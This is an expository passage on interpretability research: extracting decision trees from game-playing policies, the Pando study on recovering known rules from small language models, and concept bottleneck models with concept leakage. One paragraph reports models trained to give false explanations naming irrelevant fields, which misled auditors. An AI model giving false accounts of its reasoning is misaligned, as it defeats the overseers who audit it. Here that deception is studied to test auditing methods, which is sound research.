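The printed tree for Ms. Pac-Man is small but hard to interpret. In one example, the tree chooses move 7 because feature 13 is 6.81, which is above 0.81; feature 7 is 0, which is below 1.97; and feature 11 is 11.71, which is below 20.08. The researchers asked a language model to explain this decision in plain words, but the explanation only restated these comparisons, because nobody knows whether feature 13 has to do with a ghost, a wall or something with no name. *ReShap* lists this loss of meaning among its limitations.

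The 50 people in the user study received the values of some features for each of four situations, followed the tree, and said which move it led to. Afterwards they rated how much they trusted the tree. The paper charts their answers to each question separately and gives no overall accuracy.

The questions also don't seem to match the tree printed in the paper. They give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, whereas the printed tree first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. They do fit a tree in an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which tested 30 people. In one question, feature 12 is 6,892.513 (the earlier tree's cut-off is 14,173.283), feature 4 is 765.015 (cut-off 2,304.729) and feature 2 is 6,187.522 (cut-off 6,694.608), so a participant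 would make three comparisons and answer "move 7".

Qian and colleagues fitted that tree to just 36 situations, chosen because they lay on the boundary between two moves. The user study may therefore have tested a different tree from the one whose scores *ReShap* reports. Either way, people could answer correctly without learning anything about how to play Ms. Pac-Man. The tree is simulatable in Lipton's sense, but readers can't tell what its questions mean.

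In Lunar Lander, named features make the tree's decisions easy to understand. The eight features describe the lander's position, speed, tilt, rate of rotation, and whether each leg touches the ground. In one example, the lander is falling at 0.58 and barely rotating, and the tree fires the main engine. But the simulation supplies these features, so the tree doesn't have to extract them from an image.

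### Recovering a known tree from a language model

It is hard to check whether an explanation of a real network is right, because nobody knows what rule the network follows. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 720 small language models to follow decision trees chosen in advance, and tested whether those trees could be recovered.

Each model took a description with ten named fields as input and output yes or no. For one set of models, for example, the description gave facts about a car, such as its year, colour and horsepower, and the output was whether to buy it. The trees had depths of one to four. A tree of depth three tested the same three of the ten fields on every path, though the order and cut-offs could differ between branches. The researchers kept only models whose outputs matched their tree's at least 95% of the time.

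More capable language models, not people, recovered the rules. One model received ten descriptions with the trained model's answers and wrote a rule that might explain them. Another applied that rule to 90 new descriptions. In some tests, the first model also received relevance scores, which use the trained model's internal calculations to estimate how much each field affected an answer. The table shows the results for models that were not trained to explain themselves. The last two columns show how well the fields in the recovered rule matched the true ones, where 100% is a perfect match.

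| Depth of the true tree | Accuracy, answers only | Accuracy with relevance scores | Match of fields, answers only | Match of fields with relevance scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 97% | 93% | 99% |
| 2 | 84% | 90% | 76% | 90% |
| 3 | 65% | 71% | 45% | 68% |
| 4 | 57% | 61% | 34% | 57% |

The true trees gave their more common answer in 50% to 60% of cases, so at depth four the recovered rules were hardly more accurate than always giving that answer. The conditions were favourable, with clear names, few relevant fields and a rule known to be a small tree.

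The small number of examples is partly responsible. A tree of depth four has 16 leaves, and ten examples can reach at most ten of them. A simple program designed for rules that are trees, which took a vote among the trees that fitted the examples, reached only 58% at depth four. So a better language model would probably not help much without more examples. Zhong and colleagues found that every method improved with more examples.

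The relevance scores helped more with finding the right fields than with predicting answers. A tree of depth four uses only four fields but has 15 questions, and each question can have its own cut-off. Knowing that horsepower matters doesn't reveal whether the cut-off is 150 or 200, or whether it changes with the car's colour. Most other methods of looking inside the models, including two that try to identify their internal concepts or trace their calculations, helped little or not at all.

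Asking a model for its reasons helped only when the reasons were true. Explanations raised average accuracy from 73% to 82% when Zhong and colleagues had trained the models to explain their real rule, but lowered it from 75% to 73% when the models had been trained to give false explanations that named irrelevant fields. An auditor of a real model doesn't know whether its explanations are true.

These results show that a rule simple enough to draw by hand can be hard to find once a network has learned it, even when the features have names. They don't show that imitation must fail at depth four, because the recovery here relied on ten random cases, while the extraction method of Bastani and colleagues can test a network on thousands of carefully chosen ones.

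### Predicting concepts first

A concept bottleneck model starts from names that people already use. It first predicts a set of concepts from the raw input, and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. In symbols,

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c),$$

where $x$ is the image, $g$ is a neural network, $\hat c$ is the list of predicted concepts, and $f$ is a simple model such as a weighted sum or a small tree. Moving a bird across the photograph changes thousands of pixels, but if the network does its job, "black wing" stays true.

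Pang Wei Koh and colleagues gave this design its name in 2020 and tested it on two kinds of image:

1. They began with images that people had labelled with concepts as well as answers. For photographs of 200 bird species there were 112 concepts, such as the colour of the wing and the shape of the beak. For X-rays of knees there were ten, such as bone spurs and a narrow gap between the bones.
2. They trained a network to predict the concepts from the image.
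3. They trained the final model to predict the species, or the severity of arthritis, from the concepts.
4. In one version they trained both parts together, so that the network was rewarded for correct answers as well as correct concepts.

On the X-rays, the bottleneck models were at least as accurate as an ordinary network. On the birds, limiting the model to 112 named concepts made it less accurate. The ordinary network identified about 82% of photographs correctly, compared with 80% for the bottleneck model whose parts were trained together and 76% for the one whose parts were trained separately.

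A user can correct a concept that the network gets wrong. Suppose the final model for knees is

$$\text{severity}=0.5+1.5\times\text{narrow gap}+1.0\times\text{bone spurs},$$

and the network gives a score of 0.9 for a narrow gap and 0.2 for bone spurs. The predicted severity is $0.5+1.35+0.2=2.05$. A doctor who can see a clear spur on the X-ray changes 0.2 to 1, and the prediction rises to 2.85. The doctor doesn't need to know anything about the network. Nobody could fix a pixel tree this way, because there is no pixel for "bone spur".

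Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predictions with the recorded labels. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Doctors would make some mistakes, so the benefit in a hospital could be smaller.

The bird labels show why even human-named concepts need checking. Different people had labelled the photographs inconsistently, so the researchers used a majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same labels. If most crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow was given that label, including one whose wings were hidden behind a branch. The concept "black wing" then meant "belongs to a species that usually has black wings". A network can learn to predict that by recognising the species first, which reverses the order suggested by the model's diagram.

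### When a concept carries hidden information

A concept score can contain more information than its name conveys, a problem known as leakage. Suppose a model has to distinguish two bird species that both have red beaks, and "red beak" is its only concept. The network could give one species a score of 0.95 and the other 0.90. A final tree that splits the score at 0.92 can then separate the species perfectly, even though a reader would take both scores to mean that the beak is red.

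The question appears to be about colour, but the network has used the score to pass on its guess about the species. Training both parts together encourages this, because passing on useful information improves accuracy. Scores leave plenty of room for it, since three scores with two decimal places have about a million combinations, while three yes-or-no concepts have only eight.

Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in 2021 and found that the obvious fixes didn't fully remove it. In the same year, Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to check which parts of an image a bottleneck model used to predict a concept. The highlighted pixels often had no sensible connection to the concept's name.

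There are several ways to test a model for leakage:

- **Compare it with the true labels.** If two species have identical concept labels, no model that uses only those labels can tell them apart. Accuracy above chance must come from extra information in the scores.
- **Round the scores to yes or no.** In the red-beak example, both species get a 1 and accuracy falls to 50%. A fall in accuracy isn't always a sign of leakage, because rounding also removes honest uncertainty about whether a beak is red.
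- **Predict one concept from another's score.** If the score for "red beak" reveals the length of the tail better than the true beak colour does, it contains information about the tail. Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed measures of this kind in 2023.
- **Cover part of the image.** If hiding the beak hardly changes the "red beak" score, the network must be getting it from somewhere else.

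Using only yes-or-no concepts removes the decimals that can hide extra information, but any concept missing from the list then reduces the model's accuracy more. Marton Havasi and colleagues suggested in 2022 that designers could add a separate, unnamed channel for whatever the concepts leave out. Readers can then at least see how much of the answer is unexplained, which is better than having that information hidden in the score for a concept such as beak colour.

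### Letting a language model choose the concepts

Labelling thousands of images with 112 concepts takes a lot of work, so researchers have used language models to help. In 2023 Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues asked one to list features that distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. A second model, trained to match images with text, then scored how well each photograph fitted each feature. The resulting bottleneck model used thousands of concepts and was about 72% accurate, compared with 76% for the ordinary network.

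Chung-En Sun and colleagues extended this approach to text in 2025. A language model proposed about 200 to 500 concepts for each of four classification tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic. Another model scored the training texts on every concept, so nobody had to label them by hand. Accuracy was within about a percentage point of an ordinary language model's. Human raters also found that texts with high scores for a concept matched its name better than would be expected by chance.

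The researchers also built a version that generates text, which a user can steer by raising or lowering a named concept. But writing a sentence takes far more information than any list of concepts contains, so this version also has unnamed parts. A reader who looks only at the named concepts doesn't see the whole calculation.

High accuracy is not evidence that the proposed concepts mean what their names say. Suppose the image model stores each picture as 512 numbers, $z$, and a phrase's score is a weighted sum of them, $s_j=t_j\cdot z$. With 512 phrases we can write all the scores together as

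$$s=Tz,\qquad\text{so}\qquad z=T^{-1}s,$$

as long as no phrase's weights are a combination of the others'. The scores then contain everything that was in the original 512 numbers. A final weighted sum of the scores can do whatever a weighted sum of the original numbers could, whether the phrases are "black wing" and "curved beak" or "Tuesday" and "tax return".

An Yan and colleagues reported in 2023 that, across eight datasets, large sets of phrases from a language model performed almost the same as random words. A model with hundreds of concepts can therefore be accurate and have a sensible name beside every number even if the names have little to do with how it works. Ruling this out requires checking the individual concepts.

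### Can anyone read the final step?

Even if every concept matches its name, the final model can be too large to read. With 112 concepts and 200 species, a model that computes a weighted sum for each species has 22,400 weights. A tree that can predict any of the 200 species needs at least 200 leaves, about 18 times as many as the largest tree in the animal study, and its longest path has at least eight questions.

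Oikarinen and colleagues limited the final step to about 25 to 35 concepts for each class. Someone who wants to know why the model called a photograph a fox can read that class's concepts in a few minutes, but an auditor checking all 1,000 classes would still have around 30,000 weights to read.

Mistakes also add up when a model uses many concepts. The networks in the bird experiment predicted about 97% of concept labels correctly, but with 112 concepts, that leaves an average of more than three wrong labels per photograph. A user who wants to correct them has to find them first, and may have to look through the whole list.

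Shorter lists may be enough for some tasks. In the same study that tested random words, Yan and colleagues searched for a small set of useful phrases. With just 32, they could distinguish the 200 bird species almost as accurately as with about 10,000. A person could test 32 concepts one at a time, for example by covering the relevant part of the bird. But the model would still have to choose among 200 species, so a weighted sum for each species would have $32\times200=6{,}400$ weights in total, and a tree would need 200 leaves.
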